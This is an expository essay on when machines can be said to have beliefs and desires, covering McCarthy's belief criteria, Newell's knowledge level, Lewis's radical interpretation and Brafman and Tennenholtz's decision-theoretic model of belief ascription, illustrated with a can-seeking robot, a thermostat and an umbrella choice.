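# Grounding and Adequacy: When an Artificial Agent Can Be Said to Have Beliefs and Desires

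## The two questions and the levels of description they concern

Engineers, users and philosophers often say that a chess program wants to trade queens or that a thermostat thinks the room is cold, as if they were talking about people. Such talk raises two questions. The question of grounding is what determines the beliefs and desires of a machine that has them, and the question of adequacy is which machines have them at all. The computer scientists Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz named these questions in *Belief Ascription and Mental-level Modelling* (1994), and much older disputes in the philosophy of mind bear on both.

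*Action Prediction Using a Mental-Level Model* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1995) describes a robot that must find a small can at one of three places, A, B or C. The robot can move in any direction and can recognise a can from two metres away. Suppose it sets off towards A, and someone watching remarks that it believes the can is at A. What would make that remark true? It might be an entry in the robot's memory, the route the robot takes, or the way it would turn if someone showed it the can at B. It can't be the can's actual position, since a belief can be false. Or perhaps nothing would make the remark true, because a small wheeled machine is not the kind of thing that has beliefs.

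### One machine at three levels

The remark about belief is one of several ways to describe the robot. A description at the *physical level* covers a system's material parts and the laws they obey. A battery drives current through the motors, the wheels grip the floor, and light from the can raises a voltage in a sensor. A description at the *symbol level* treats the system as a program operating on data structures. One variable in the robot's memory holds a position reading, another holds a 0 until the camera detects a can and a 1 afterwards, and a routine looks up a heading for each pair of values. A description at the *mental level* uses beliefs, desires or goals, and choice. The robot wants to reach the can by a short route, believes the can is at A or B, and takes the path that looks best given that belief. All three descriptions could be true of the same robot at the same time, and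 the mental description could fit even if no variable in the program had a name that referred to belief.

Brafman and Tennenholtz wanted mental descriptions because an observer often has neither a robot's wiring diagram nor its source code, but can see what the robot does and usually knows something about its purpose. Even someone who has the code may want a mental description. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) noted that even when a program's complete listing is available, its state at a given moment may be hidden, a simulation of the program and its surroundings might run a billion times too slowly, and no finite number of simulations would establish a general statement about its behaviour. He also pointed out that programmers often find a fault by first working out which false belief the program has, then looking for the code that produced it.

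Mental descriptions are convenient, but they specify behavior much less completely than a program does. A program listing and its inputs determine what a computer does next, so a programmer can ignore the transistors. But if the robot wants the can, believes it is at A or B, and would do equally well by checking either place first, its beliefs and desires don't determine which way it turns. One has to look at the program to find out.

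*The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980) sets out the hierarchy that computer engineers use, from electronic devices through circuits and logic up to programs, and proposes a further level of knowledge and goals directly above the program. Nobody disputes the familiar levels, and engineers can define each of them both on its own terms and in terms of the level below. For instance, a bit is a unit of the logic level, and in the circuit it is a voltage, high for one value and low for the other.

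Newell, another of AI's founders, insisted that such levels are more than optional abstractions. One can always ignore an object's looks and consider only its mass, because every physical object has a mass. But not every electronic circuit can be described in bits. Although an audio amplifier obeys the same electrical laws as a processor, its voltages vary continuously, so it has no bits to describe.

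Both questions are easy to answer for bits, because people designed digital circuits to make them so. A convention about which voltages count as high and which as low links bits to voltages, and a circuit has bits if its voltages settle reliably into one band or the other. Neither question has an agreed answer for beliefs.

### Belief, desire and goal

Philosophers class belief and desire as *propositional attitudes*. The sentence "Galileo believes that the earth moves" reports one such state, in which Galileo has the attitude of believing toward the proposition that the earth moves. Someone else could hope or fear that the earth moves. Philosophers disagree about what these states are, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* shows, and a few doubt that there are any.

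The usual way to tell belief from desire is by *direction of fit*. A belief is supposed to fit the world, and it is true if and only if the world is as the believer takes it to be. With a desire, the world is supposed to fit the desire, which is satisfied if and only if things come to be as the subject wants. So if the robot believes the can is at A when it is at B, the belief is mistaken. If the robot wants to be next to the can and is not, the desire is unsatisfied but not mistaken.

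In AI, a *goal* is a state of affairs that a system acts to bring about. Desires also vary in strength, so Brafman and Tennenholtz gave their robot a numerical score for each possible future, with shorter trips to the can scoring higher. A robot that treats both A and B as plausible locations for the can believes only that the can is at A or B. To believe that the can is at A, the robot must have set B and C aside.

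None of this requires the robot to feel anything. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theorists have written as if beliefs and desires, unlike pains, have no felt quality. Ordinary cases support this view. Someone may want for months to propose to a partner and go whole days without thinking of it. If speaking a language involves knowing its grammar, then speakers have beliefs about grammar that they cannot bring to mind. John Searle, however, held that a mental state must be at least potentially conscious, so anyone who agrees with him has to settle whether a machine could be conscious before granting it any beliefs. McCarthy instead proposed ascribing mental qualities one at a time, even to a machine that lacks some of the qualities people group together as a mind. The questions of grounding and adequacy make most sense on McCarthy's approach, though Searle's view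 amounts to a strict answer to the question of adequacy.

### The two questions

Brafman and Tennenholtz (1994) described two unresolved problems. The question of grounding is "what links a system's symbol or physical level with its beliefs?" and the question of adequacy is "when can we treat an entity as having beliefs?" Both questions mention only belief, but they also arise for desire. *Modeling agents as qualitative decision makers*, their 1997 paper, applies the term "grounding" to every component of its model (beliefs, preferences and the strategy for choosing) and grounds the model in the agent's actions. The 1994 wording suggests looking for the link inside the machine, whereas their own answer depends on what the machine does. Both kinds of answer count as grounding, and much of the later disagreement is about which kind is right.

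Answering one question does not answer the other. Suppose everyone agreed that a system's beliefs are whichever beliefs would make its actions the best means to its goals. People would then know how to work out what any believer believes. But they could also apply the rule to a stone rolling downhill, assign it the goal of reaching the valley floor, and derive a belief that the valley floor lies downhill. Agreeing on the rule would not settle whether the stone is a believer at all.

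The reverse also holds. *Ascriptionism* (McCarthy, 1983) describes a child who says of the family dog, "Fido thinks the bone is in my left hand." Most people would grant that a dog can think such a thing. But the child cannot explain what in Fido's brain or behavior makes this a belief about the left hand rather than the right, and few adults could.

The two questions are not entirely independent, though. Given a robot's goal and its strategy for choosing, there may be no set of beliefs under which its actions make sense, in which case the robot has no beliefs according to that grounding rule. The adequacy results of Brafman and Tennenholtz are of this type. They looked for the conditions under which a mental-level model of a system exists, and described a class of "goal-seeking" agents for which one does. So a theory of grounding can yield a necessary condition for having beliefs. The stone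 raises a problem about sufficiency, so one can accept everything they proved and still want a further condition that excludes stones.

McCarthy thought it was a mistake to search for such conditions. In the 1983 note he held that observers ascribe beliefs much as a physicist ascribes entropy or momentum, and that research should concentrate on the clear cases where almost everyone agrees. The child did not learn to talk about Fido by learning a rule of the form "X believes Y if and only if...", and people's verdicts on odd cases shift with circumstances they would later call irrelevant. This is a good reason not to expect a sharp line from everyday usage, but it is a weaker objection to a condition stated for a particular model. Classical thermodynamics defines entropy for systems in equilibrium, so physicists have reason to ask whether a given system is in equilibrium. Concentrating on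 the clear cases would also leave out most of the machines that people argue about.

A further question is *uniqueness*, because a system that admits one mental description may admit several, just as an equation may have several solutions. The robot that heads for A may want the can and believe it is at A, or it may want to keep away from the can and believe it is at C. Its first few metres of travel fit both descriptions, and if they also agree about every future movement, observation cannot distinguish them. In 1997, Brafman and Tennenholtz proposed two criteria for choosing between models that fit the same behaviour, and gave conditions under which the criteria leave exactly one model. The mathematics does not settle the philosophical question of whether such criteria identify what the machine believes or merely select a convenient description.

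### Symbol grounding, and beliefs by design

The word "grounding" has another use in AI that is easily confused with this one. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the symbols in a formal system could have a meaning of their own when the system handles them only by their shapes and the only evident meaning is in the minds of its users. Harnad compared this to learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where each unfamiliar string of characters is defined only by other unfamiliar strings.

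Harnad's problem concerns what the symbols inside a machine mean, whereas the grounding question concerns what makes it true that a whole system believes something. A steering mechanism of springs and levers has no symbols and so no symbol grounding problem, but one can still ask what would make it true that the mechanism believes the can is at A. A string in the robot's memory could also mean that the can is at A without being a belief, since it might be in a list of guesses to check, places where the robot is supposed to put cans, or possibilities it has ruled out. Both problems arise for theories that identify beliefs with inner representations, because such theories have to explain what a representation means and what makes it a belief.

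Ascribing beliefs to a machine can also be confused with programming them into it, because much AI research on belief has been about how a programmer should represent a machine's knowledge and how the machine should revise it when new information arrives. Brafman and Tennenholtz distinguish that work from their own, which was about *ascription*, an observer's assignment of mental states to a system that may contain nothing resembling them. The robot might run a textbook procedure for revising beliefs, or it might have no explicit beliefs and "update" through an obscure routine in assembler code. If the two versions move identically, an observer who goes by behaviour will ascribe the same beliefs to both.

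Ascription can still be necessary when a programmer can inspect a machine's files, because a file's name is little evidence of what the machine believes. If a programmer creates a database called "beliefs" and the robot's steering routine never reads it, there is little reason to say that the robot believes its contents. Design does give a reason to expect ascription to work. Brafman and Tennenholtz assumed that a machine acts as an agent of its designer, who had some purpose and some assumptions in mind, so it should make sense to model the machine accordingly. This assumption is plausible for a robot programmed to fetch cans, but weaker for a machine that acquired its behaviour through training, because no designer planned the individual steps.

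### The main answers

McCarthy and Newell each held a version of the view that a system has the beliefs and desires that the best overall interpretation of all its behaviour and circumstances would assign to it. Brafman and Tennenholtz relied more narrowly on choice, ascribing whatever beliefs would make a system's actions come out best under a stated decision rule. In *On the Foundations of Qualitative Decision Theory* (1996), they proved which patterns of behaviour fit one such rule, maximin, under which an agent takes the option whose worst outcome is best. Other theorists start with the machine's internal states and define a function from those states to probabilities, which they interpret as its beliefs. These proposals are mainly about grounding.

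Some theorists propose tests for adequacy. A system might qualify if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do, an idea close to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. Another possible test is whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects. This test is causal and requires interfering with the system or its surroundings. Other philosophers think no behavioural test could be enough. They hold that belief requires the right kind of inner structure, and some say it also requires the right history, so a robot could search for cans exactly as a believer would without having any beliefs.

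## Beliefs as the best overall reading of a system

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy starts with two standards for ascribing beliefs to a machine. An ascription is *legitimate* when it expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person. It is *useful* when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, explain or predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it. An ascription can meet one standard and fail the other. McCarthy thought it legitimate to say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold, although nobody needs to say so to understand thermostats. Saying that a car hates cold mornings may remind its driver to warm up the engine, but the remark does not express the same information about the car that it would express about a person.

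McCarthy holds that information requires a space of possibilities. To be informative, a statement about the robot's beliefs has to distinguish the robot's present state from its earlier or later states, from the states it would have been in under other conditions, or from the states of other machines. "It believes the can is at A" is informative because the robot might have believed the can was at B.

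Besides hidden states and slow simulations, McCarthy gave two other reasons for ascribing beliefs to a program whose complete listing is available. Its beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than its code, and they may be the best way to express how it differs from another program. His example was a time-sharing system, which divides one computer among many users. Suppose a user complains that the system will not run his program. Perhaps it believes that he doesn't want to run, has just run, or has used up his quota. A maintainer who did not write the system can often test these guesses with little knowledge of its inner workings.

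These reasons all come from limits on what people can find out, but McCarthy thought that even beings with complete information about their world would need to ascribe beliefs to one another. His example used the Game of Life, the mathematician John Conway's grid of cells that switch on and off under a fixed rule. He imagined robots built out of these cells that know the rule and the complete starting state of their world. They still can't predict their world by simulating it, because a simulation inside the world runs more slowly than the world does. There can't be a general shortcut either, because a robot could use it to predict its own next action and then do something else. McCarthy claimed, without offering a proof, that a successful robot would have to predict the others by assuming that they do what they believe will achieve their goals.

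The Life robots show at most that beliefs are hard to do without. McCarthy proposed two new kinds of definition to explain what makes one ascription of belief right and another wrong, which the robot example leaves open.

### Concepts that belong to a coarser theory

A ski instructor remarks that a pupil wouldn't have fallen if he had bent his knees in the turn. Another instructor replies that the pupil fell because he didn't put his weight on his downhill ski. They watch a film of the fall and agree that the problem was his knees. According to McCarthy, they can agree because they share a theory of skiing, and their verdict may be rigorous within that theory. Neither instructor has to imagine a whole alternative world, as much like the real one as possible, in which the pupil placed his weight differently.

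The theory of skiing can support such verdicts because it treats the knees and the weight as separate quantities, so one can change while the other stays fixed. McCarthy gave a numerical example in which a quantity *u* depends on three others, *u = f(x, y, z)*, with *f(1, 1, 1) = 3* and *f(2, 1, 1) = 5*, and *x*, *y* and *z* are all 1. Within the theory, *u* is 3 but would be 5 if *x* were 2, because the supposition changes *x* and nothing else. In the world, whatever made *x* equal 2 might also make *y* equal 3, and then *u* might not be 5. The counterfactual may therefore have no definite truth value as a statement about the world as a whole, even though it has one in the theory.

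McCarthy called this *definition relative to an approximate theory*. A detailed theory describes the world with states *s*, and a coarser theory with states *s′*. Whenever the coarser theory applies, some *s′* corresponds to *s*, and certain quantities in the two theories agree. But the coarser theory may also contain quantities that match nothing in the detailed one. Someone might still define them in terms of *s*, but the definition would often look arbitrary, because people have only used these concepts inside the coarser theory.

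McCarthy's main example was deliberate action. A machine's output is a deliberate action if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. Applying this test to the robot's turn towards A means changing the robot's intention and keeping everything else the same. There may be no single way to do that to the robot's circuits, since many different rearrangements of voltages would count as a different intention, and most would change other things too. A theory that describes the robot by its beliefs and intentions represents each separately, so the test has a definite result in that theory. McCarthy expected concepts like this to seem to vanish when people look for them in the full physical state of the world, and he didn't think this made them less useful.

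The method usefully separates two kinds of disagreement. People who accept the same theory of the robot can settle whether its turn was deliberate as a technical matter, even if they disagree about whether the theory deserves acceptance. But their answer then depends heavily on the theory being right. Instructors trust their theory of skiing because it has worked for many pupils, while a theory of the beliefs and intentions of a new kind of machine has no such record.

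### Judging a whole set of beliefs at once

For a single machine of known design, McCarthy defines belief with a predicate *B(s, p)*, which means that the machine believes the sentence *p* when it is in state *s*. For instance, a programmer might stipulate that a robot believes a can is in view whenever a certain variable holds a 1. McCarthy thought it was impossible to give a general definition of this type, with a single formula covering every machine in every environment.

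He therefore proposed a *second-order structural definition*, a condition *β(W, M, B)* that holds when the predicate *B* is a good notion of belief for machine *M* in world *W*. *B* is good if it assigns the beliefs we would expect the machine to have, whether or not they are true. The sentences *p* that express these beliefs belong to a language the observer chooses for convenience, and the machine need not contain them in any form. This lets an observer use English sentences to describe the beliefs of a dog or a corporation.

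Although *β* takes behaviour into account, McCarthy did not want to define each belief by the behaviour it produces, because one mental quality may prevent another from showing. Someone may think you are thick-headed, for example, but be too polite to say so. McCarthy also imagined a strict behaviourist trying to understand a computer by defining its qualities one at a time. The behaviourist would make no progress, whereas someone who postulated a memory, an arithmetic unit and a control structure together could derive predictions and test them. McCarthy gave a similar answer to the philosopher Donald Davidson, who had argued that nobody could define an artificial man's mental states physically, even knowing every detail of his construction. McCarthy thought Davidson's arguments worked against first-order definitions but not against second-order ones.

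He then listed seven criteria for a good *B*:

- **Obvious consequences.** The machine's beliefs should include sufficiently obvious consequences of one another. If the robot believes that the can is at A or B, and that it is not at B, it should also believe that the can is at A.
- **Reasonable change.** New beliefs should follow from old ones, at least plausibly, or arrive as observations or messages, and the whole set should not change too rapidly.
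- **Consistency.** The beliefs should be as consistent as possible, although McCarthy expected that we would sometimes have to ascribe inconsistent beliefs to machines and people.
- **Rational action.** Some beliefs have the form "It would be good if...", and these express goals. The more of the machine's behaviour we can explain as doing what it believes will achieve its goals, the better.
- **Sincere communication.** If the machine makes assertions, it should believe them, unless we are also ascribing a goal that involves lying.
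- **Introspection.** Sometimes we will want to ascribe beliefs about the machine's own state, such as the belief that it does not know how to fly to Boston.
- **Economy.** Fewer beliefs are better than more, and stable beliefs are better than changeable ones, provided they account equally well for what the machine does.

These criteria apply to a whole system of beliefs. For single beliefs, McCarthy proposed that a machine believes *p* in state *s* if every reasonably good *B* assigns it that belief. He pointed out that a second-order definition doesn't guarantee that a good *B* exists or that there is only one. For a particular machine, the adequacy question is whether any good *B* assigns it beliefs, and the uniqueness question is whether only one does.

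### The thermostat and the stone

McCarthy's simplest example, offered partly as a provocation, was a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. He ascribed to it only three possible beliefs, "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK", and the goal that the room should be OK.

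This *B* meets the criteria fairly well. The beliefs come from observation, they don't conflict, and they lead to the actions that the goal calls for. The thermostat draws no inferences and issues only commands, so the criteria about obvious consequences and sincere communication hardly apply. It has no introspective beliefs, such as a belief that it believes the room is too hot. The economy criterion rules out all other beliefs, including any about the weather, the battle of Waterloo, or even whether the heat is on. The thermostat also doesn't need to understand the concept "too cold", since the internal structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to our language, not the thermostat's.

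McCarthy admitted that the gain in understanding is modest. It is larger for thermostats as a class, because one may sense heat with a metal strip and another with a chip, yet the same three beliefs fit both. He also described a fault in his own heating system where mental terms helped separate errors of belief from failures of action. The upstairs was too hot, and the upstairs thermostat could have mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat could have mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. A controller had tried to turn off the flow of hot water but couldn't, because a valve had stuck.

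Now suppose someone cuts the wires between the thermostat and the furnace. The thermostat's messages no longer reach anything, so it can do nothing about its goal, and the criterion of rational action gives less support to the ascription than before. McCarthy still wanted to say that the thermostat knows whether the room is too cold, since this would help whoever has to repair it. He defended the ascription by saying that we are entitled to describe the object as a broken temperature control system and not merely as a collection of parts. That is sensible, but it brings in something missing from the seven criteria, namely what kind of thing the object is supposed to be. (Searle, for his part, held that any theory on which thermostats have beliefs is refuted by that result.)

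McCarthy appealed to economy to avoid assigning beliefs to stones. He preferred *B₁* to *B₂* if *B₂* assigned a machine all the beliefs that *B₁* did and others besides, but explained no more of its changes of state and outputs. A stone that never changes or does anything leaves nothing to explain, so a *B* that assigns it no beliefs explains as much as any other and is preferred because it is more economical.

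A stone rolling downhill is harder to exclude, because it does change. Physics explains its path without beliefs, but it explains the thermostat without them too, so if a physical explanation were enough to rule out beliefs on grounds of economy, the thermostat would have none either. If only explanations by beliefs and goals count, then a desire to reach the valley floor partly explains why the stone rolls towards it. McCarthy's point about information helps more, because if the stone always believes that the valley floor lies downhill, the belief doesn't distinguish any of its states from the others, while the thermostat's belief varies with the room. An interpreter could still ascribe changing beliefs about its height to the stone. McCarthy's best reply is probably that a stone has no input lines to receive observations, but he never made input lines a requirement for belief.

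### Newell's knowledge level

Newell noticed that McCarthy had made many of the same points, though without proposing a new level of computer systems. At Newell's knowledge level, a system is an agent with goals, knowledge and a body that can act. One law governs its behaviour, the *principle of rationality*: if the agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Newell defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to the agent so that its behaviour follows from this principle. By "knowledge" he meant roughly what philosophers call belief, since he allowed that it could be wrong.

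Newell treated this definition, which can look circular, more like an equation. The observer knows the agent's actions and environment, infers its goals, and solves for the knowledge that would make the principle hold. The definition consists entirely of McCarthy's criterion of rational action, with no separate requirement of consistency or economy. Newell's proposal is therefore simpler than McCarthy's, but it gives less guidance on choosing between rival solutions.

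Newell also denied that knowledge is a data structure inside the agent. He asked how many things a good chess player knows about a position, such as whether the queen can take the pawn now, or could do so next move, or if the bishop moved, or if the rook were gone. An observer who doesn't know how the player thinks can't list them all in advance. The player contains data structures together with processes that can work out such answers when they matter.

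This led Newell to credit an agent with everything that follows from what it knows. McCarthy had asked only for the obvious consequences, and philosophers had long objected that nobody knows every consequence of a set of axioms. Newell accepted the objection and replied that the knowledge level is only an approximation. It predicts well that people can find their way to their own bedrooms, but it is poor at predicting whether they will remember a telephone number they have just looked up, which requires a model of their memory and processing at the symbol level.

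The principle of rationality often fails to single out an action even when the approximation is good. If two actions both lead to the goal, as when the robot could check either A or B first, the principle selects both. Newell added a preference for actions that serve several goals at once, but some goals conflict. He illustrated this with Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a princess's lover must open one of two doors. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is her beautiful rival, whom he will have to marry. The princess knows which is which and signals to him, but the story ends without revealing which door she chose. Newell argued that we might not be able to work out her choice even from a complete account of her knowledge and goals. He called this *radical incompleteness*, because whole ranges of behaviour may have no explanation at the knowledge level.

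Newell thought that filling the gap by giving the agent a complete ranking of all possible outcomes would abandon the enterprise, because the ranking would then specify every choice and knowledge of the task would no longer connect actions with goals. Despite the gap, he counted the knowledge level as real, like the levels below it, and presented this as a scientific hypothesis that could be wrong. The incompleteness makes the hypothesis difficult to test, because a prediction may fail either because the observer ascribed the wrong knowledge or because that stretch of behaviour has no knowledge-level description.

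### Lewis and the facts about Karl

In *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history, the particles he consists of and how he would move in other circumstances, but nothing about his mind or language. He then asks how the physical facts determine what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. This is the grounding question asked about a person, since it concerns what settles the mental facts, not how someone could get to know Karl in practice. Lewis assumed that two physically identical Karls could not differ in their beliefs, desires or meanings.

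Lewis's answer has the same form as McCarthy's second-order definition. A set of beliefs, desires and meanings is Karl's if it more or less conforms to the principles of our common-sense theory of persons. Of the six principles Lewis listed, two matter most for belief and desire. Under the *Rationalization Principle*, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis hoped to spell this out with decision theory, so that Karl's actual behaviour has the highest expected utility of the alternatives. He considered decision theory a tidy statement of what everyone already assumes about choice, so he accepted the numerical desires that Newell regarded as giving up.

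The *Principle of Charity* requires that Karl believe and desire what we think he ought to. Lewis allowed that Karl may still disagree with us about some things. If Karl's evidence has been misleading, we should ascribe to him the mistakes we would have made in his place. In an improved version of the principle, some shared way of learning from evidence should lead roughly to our beliefs given our evidence, and to Karl's given his. Some shared set of basic values should similarly account for both his desires and ours.

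The other four principles concern language. Karl should take part in a convention of truthfulness, his sentences should get their meanings from a finite set of rules, his beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say, and each belief should be the same whether he expresses it in his language or we express it in ours. Lewis was inclined to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, treating his speech as one more kind of behaviour, and the meanings of his words afterwards. That order suits machines because many of them have no language. Charity is harder to apply to their desires, since it is unclear what a thermostat ought to want or which basic values it could share with us.

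Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, conceded that he had stated the problem in an "unduly individualistic way" by asking about Karl without considering others of his kind. McCarthy relied on a similar idea in his treatment of the cut wire, and preferred a belief predicate that fits a whole family of machines over one that fits a single machine. Both seem to have recognised that facts about one system alone may not determine what it believes.

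### How much the criteria leave open

McCarthy gave no weights to his seven criteria, and they can conflict. For example, adding the obvious consequences of a set of beliefs makes the set less economical, and an inconsistent set might explain a person's erratic behaviour better than any consistent one. He expected further thought to make the criteria somewhat more precise, but thought they should remain rather vague because we want to ascribe belief in a range of cases.

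This vagueness would be a serious problem if widely different sets of beliefs all scored well. McCarthy doubted that they would, and compared the problem to cryptography. A codebreaker guesses a cipher system and checks whether it turns the cryptogram into a plausible message. She never proves that her solution is unique, but codebreakers almost never find two different solutions unless the cryptogram is very short. In this analogy, *β* is the general idea of a cipher, and *B* is the particular cipher in use.

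The robot's first few metres of travel towards A would be like a very short cryptogram, since the robot could be seeking a can at A or avoiding one at C. If both readings were reasonably good, McCarthy's rule for single beliefs would give the robot only the beliefs that the two share, such as the belief that the can is not at B. Watching for longer should help eliminate rival readings, but only if an interpreter can't adjust the beliefs and goals to suit each new movement. Similarly, when each letter in a cipher always has the same substitute, every extra line of text is another chance for a wrong solution to fail. But when the substitutes can change from letter to letter with no pattern, as in a one-time pad, a cryptogram of any length fits every message of the same length. Reasonable change and economy limit an interpreter's adjustments to some extent, but McCarthy didn't state them precisely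 enough for anyone to work out how many readings survive.

McCarthy also argued that if radically different readings were common, we would notice unresolvable ambiguities in what we say about the beliefs of our acquaintances. This is weak evidence, because people share a biology and often a language and culture, so they may all settle on the same reading by habit, and their habits may not carry over to machines. Two readings that predicted exactly the same behaviour would also never produce a noticeable disagreement. Even the thermostat has a rival reading, in which it has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. McCarthy mentioned this version and said it was not clear which was better. The two readings are at least similar, since a thermostat that believes the room is at 17 degrees and should be at 20 presumably also believes that the room is too cold.

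McCarthy considered a program built to store sentences and act on what it infers from them. He hoped that his definition of belief would count those sentences as the program's beliefs, and said it would be somewhat embarrassing if someone showed that an entirely different set fit the definition equally well.

Lewis was more willing to accept some indeterminacy. If no reading satisfies all the principles perfectly, there may be many compromises between them, with nothing to make one of them the right one. He suggested the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible case. Because McCarthy's criteria are unweighted, they allow exactly this kind of indeterminacy. But Lewis refused to accept that two different readings could both satisfy every principle perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he said, this would show only that we had not yet found all the principles.

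An opposing tradition began with W. V. Quine's work on translation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* summarizes this tradition as concluding that there can never be a uniquely correct way to determine what people mean and believe. Under Lewis's reply, no proof can refute determinacy, including later proofs that many rival readings exist. But he offered the reply as a credo, not an argument, and did not suggest what the missing principles might be.

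## Grounding beliefs in choices: the qualitative decision-maker model

Brafman and Tennenholtz kept the idea behind McCarthy's and Newell's proposals, that a system's beliefs are the ones that make sense of what it does, and restated it in terms of decision theory. If an observer specifies what a machine wants and how it chooses under uncertainty, the observer can calculate which beliefs would make sense of its actions. The calculation may have one solution, several or none, so it bears on uniqueness and adequacy as well as grounding.

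### Knowledge and belief

Their 1995 paper builds the model around the robot that searches for a can at A, B or C. The robot's *local state* consists of a position reading and a record of whether the robot has seen the can. The environment's state includes the can's actual position. A *global state* combines the two. Some combinations can't occur. For example, if the position sensor is perfect, there is no global state in which the robot is in one place and its reading gives another. The global states that can occur are the *possible worlds*. Each action leads from one global state to exactly one other, so the robot is uncertain only about which world it is in.

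For a local state *l*, the set *PW(l)* contains every possible world in which the robot's local state is *l*, so the robot can't tell these worlds apart. Following earlier work by Stanley Rosenschein and by Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses, Brafman and Tennenholtz say that an agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every world in *PW(l)*. A robot with a perfect position sensor therefore knows where it is, because it gets each reading at only one position. Until it sees the can, it doesn't know where the can is, since *PW(l)* contains one world with the can at A, one with it at B and one with it at C.

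Knowledge in this sense depends on how the machine's states correlate with its surroundings, and it doesn't require stored sentences. An engineer can establish the correlation without considering what the machine wants. Such knowledge can't be mistaken, because the actual world is always one of the worlds in which the machine has its current local state.

Beliefs can be mistaken, so the model adds a *belief assignment* *B*, which gives each local state *l* a nonempty subset of *PW(l)*. The worlds in this subset are those the agent treats as plausible, and they must be worlds it could have reached by acting as it did. The robot believes whatever holds in every world in *B(l)*. If *B(l)* contains only the world with the can at A, the robot believes that the can is at A, although it knows only that the can is in one of the three places. If the can is really at C, the belief is false because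 the actual world lies outside *B(l)*.

On this definition, as on Newell's, an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. The definition also does not allow degrees of belief, since each world is either plausible or not. This is one reason for calling the model qualitative.

### From beliefs to actions

Brafman and Tennenholtz call a policy a *protocol*. It assigns an action to each local state. The robot's protocol gives a direction of travel for each position, depending on whether the robot has seen the can. Starting from a particular world, a protocol produces one sequence of global states, and the *utility function* assigns a number to each such sequence. In the example, the journey ends at the can and its utility is 30 minus the path length in metres.

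Suppose the robot treats A and B as plausible locations for the can and C as implausible. One protocol is to go to A first, then to B if the can isn't at A. A is about 11 metres away and B is about 4 metres from A, so this protocol yields a utility of 19 if the can is at A and 15 if it is at B. The pair (19, 15) is the protocol's *perceived outcome*, the list of its utilities in each plausible world. The list has no entry for C, however bad the protocol would be if the can were there.

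Suppose B is 10 metres straight ahead and A is 4 metres to its left, which roughly matches the distances above. Under another protocol, the robot heads for the point halfway between them, where it can recognise a can at either place. It travels about 12 metres in total wherever the can is, so the perceived outcome is about (18, 18). This isn't obviously better than the first protocol's (19, 15), which is better if the can is at A.

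The *decision criterion* settles such comparisons. Under maximin, the agent prefers (18, 18), since its worst case is 18 and the other protocol's is 15. The *principle of indifference* ranks lists by their average and gives the same result, since 18 is more than 17. The *agency hypothesis*, which connects all the components, is that in every local state the agent follows a protocol whose perceived outcome is most preferred, under the agent's criterion, among those of all the protocols it could follow.

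### Solving for beliefs

The agency hypothesis runs from beliefs to actions, but an observer can also use it to infer beliefs from actions. She starts with the robot's possible worlds, observed protocol, utility function and decision criterion, and looks for a belief assignment under which the agency hypothesis holds. This is a *constraint satisfaction* problem, in which each action the robot takes rules out any beliefs under which another action would have been better.

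In the example, an observer sees the robot set off along a path on the left side of the area. If it treated only one place as plausible, it would head straight for that place. If it treated B and C as plausible, it would keep further to the right, and if it treated all three as plausible, a path up the middle would be better. This leaves {A, B} as the set of places it treats as plausible. Brafman and Tennenholtz note that the answer is the same under maximin and the principle of indifference.

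This is a definite answer to the grounding question. The robot counts as believing the can is at A or B because this belief, together with its utilities and criterion, makes its protocol the best choice.

An example invented for this report shows more clearly than the robot's geometry how much the answer can depend on the criterion. Someone is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Taking it yields 4 whatever the weather, while leaving it yields 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry. An observer sees her take it and asks what she believes about the weather.

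| Plausible weather | Worst outcome: take / leave | Average outcome: take / leave | Choice under maximin | Choice under best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 4 / 0 | 4 / 0 | Take | Take |
| Dry | 4 / 10 | 4 / 10 | Leave | Leave |
| Rain or dry | 4 / 0 | 4 / 5 | Take | Leave |

If she uses maximin, taking the umbrella fits either believing that it will rain or having no opinion. If she goes by the average, it fits only the belief that it will rain. So whether the observer can conclude from this act that she expects rain depends on how she deals with uncertainty.

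If one number changed, so that leaving the umbrella yielded 5 in rain, leaving it would be better in either kind of weather. No belief set would then explain why she took it, and ascription would fail. The observer could conclude that he had the utilities wrong, that she uses another criterion, or that her behaviour isn't the kind that beliefs explain, but he couldn't tell which from the failed calculation.

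When several belief sets fit, Brafman and Tennenholtz favour the *most general belief*, which counts as many worlds as possible as plausible and so makes the fewest assumptions. In the umbrella example under maximin, this is {rain, dry}. The observer ascribes no opinion about the weather, because nothing the agent did requires one.

With maximin, if any belief set explains an action, there is a single largest one that does. An action with the best worst case over each of two sets of worlds also has the best worst case over the two combined. Averages guarantee this only when the two sets don't overlap. Suppose one action scores 2 less than its rival in the first of three worlds, 3 more in the second and 2 less in the third. Its average is higher than the rival's over the first two worlds and over the last two, but lower over all three. Two different belief sets then explain the action, and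 neither is more general than the other.

### Beliefs that change

To predict what the robot will do, an observer needs to know what it will believe next. Brafman and Tennenholtz describe prediction in three steps. The observer ascribes beliefs based on the robot's past actions, revises them using what the robot has since observed, and works out which action is best given the revised beliefs. In the example, the robot should keep going until it can tell whether the can is at A or B. If it sees the can at B, it should turn right.

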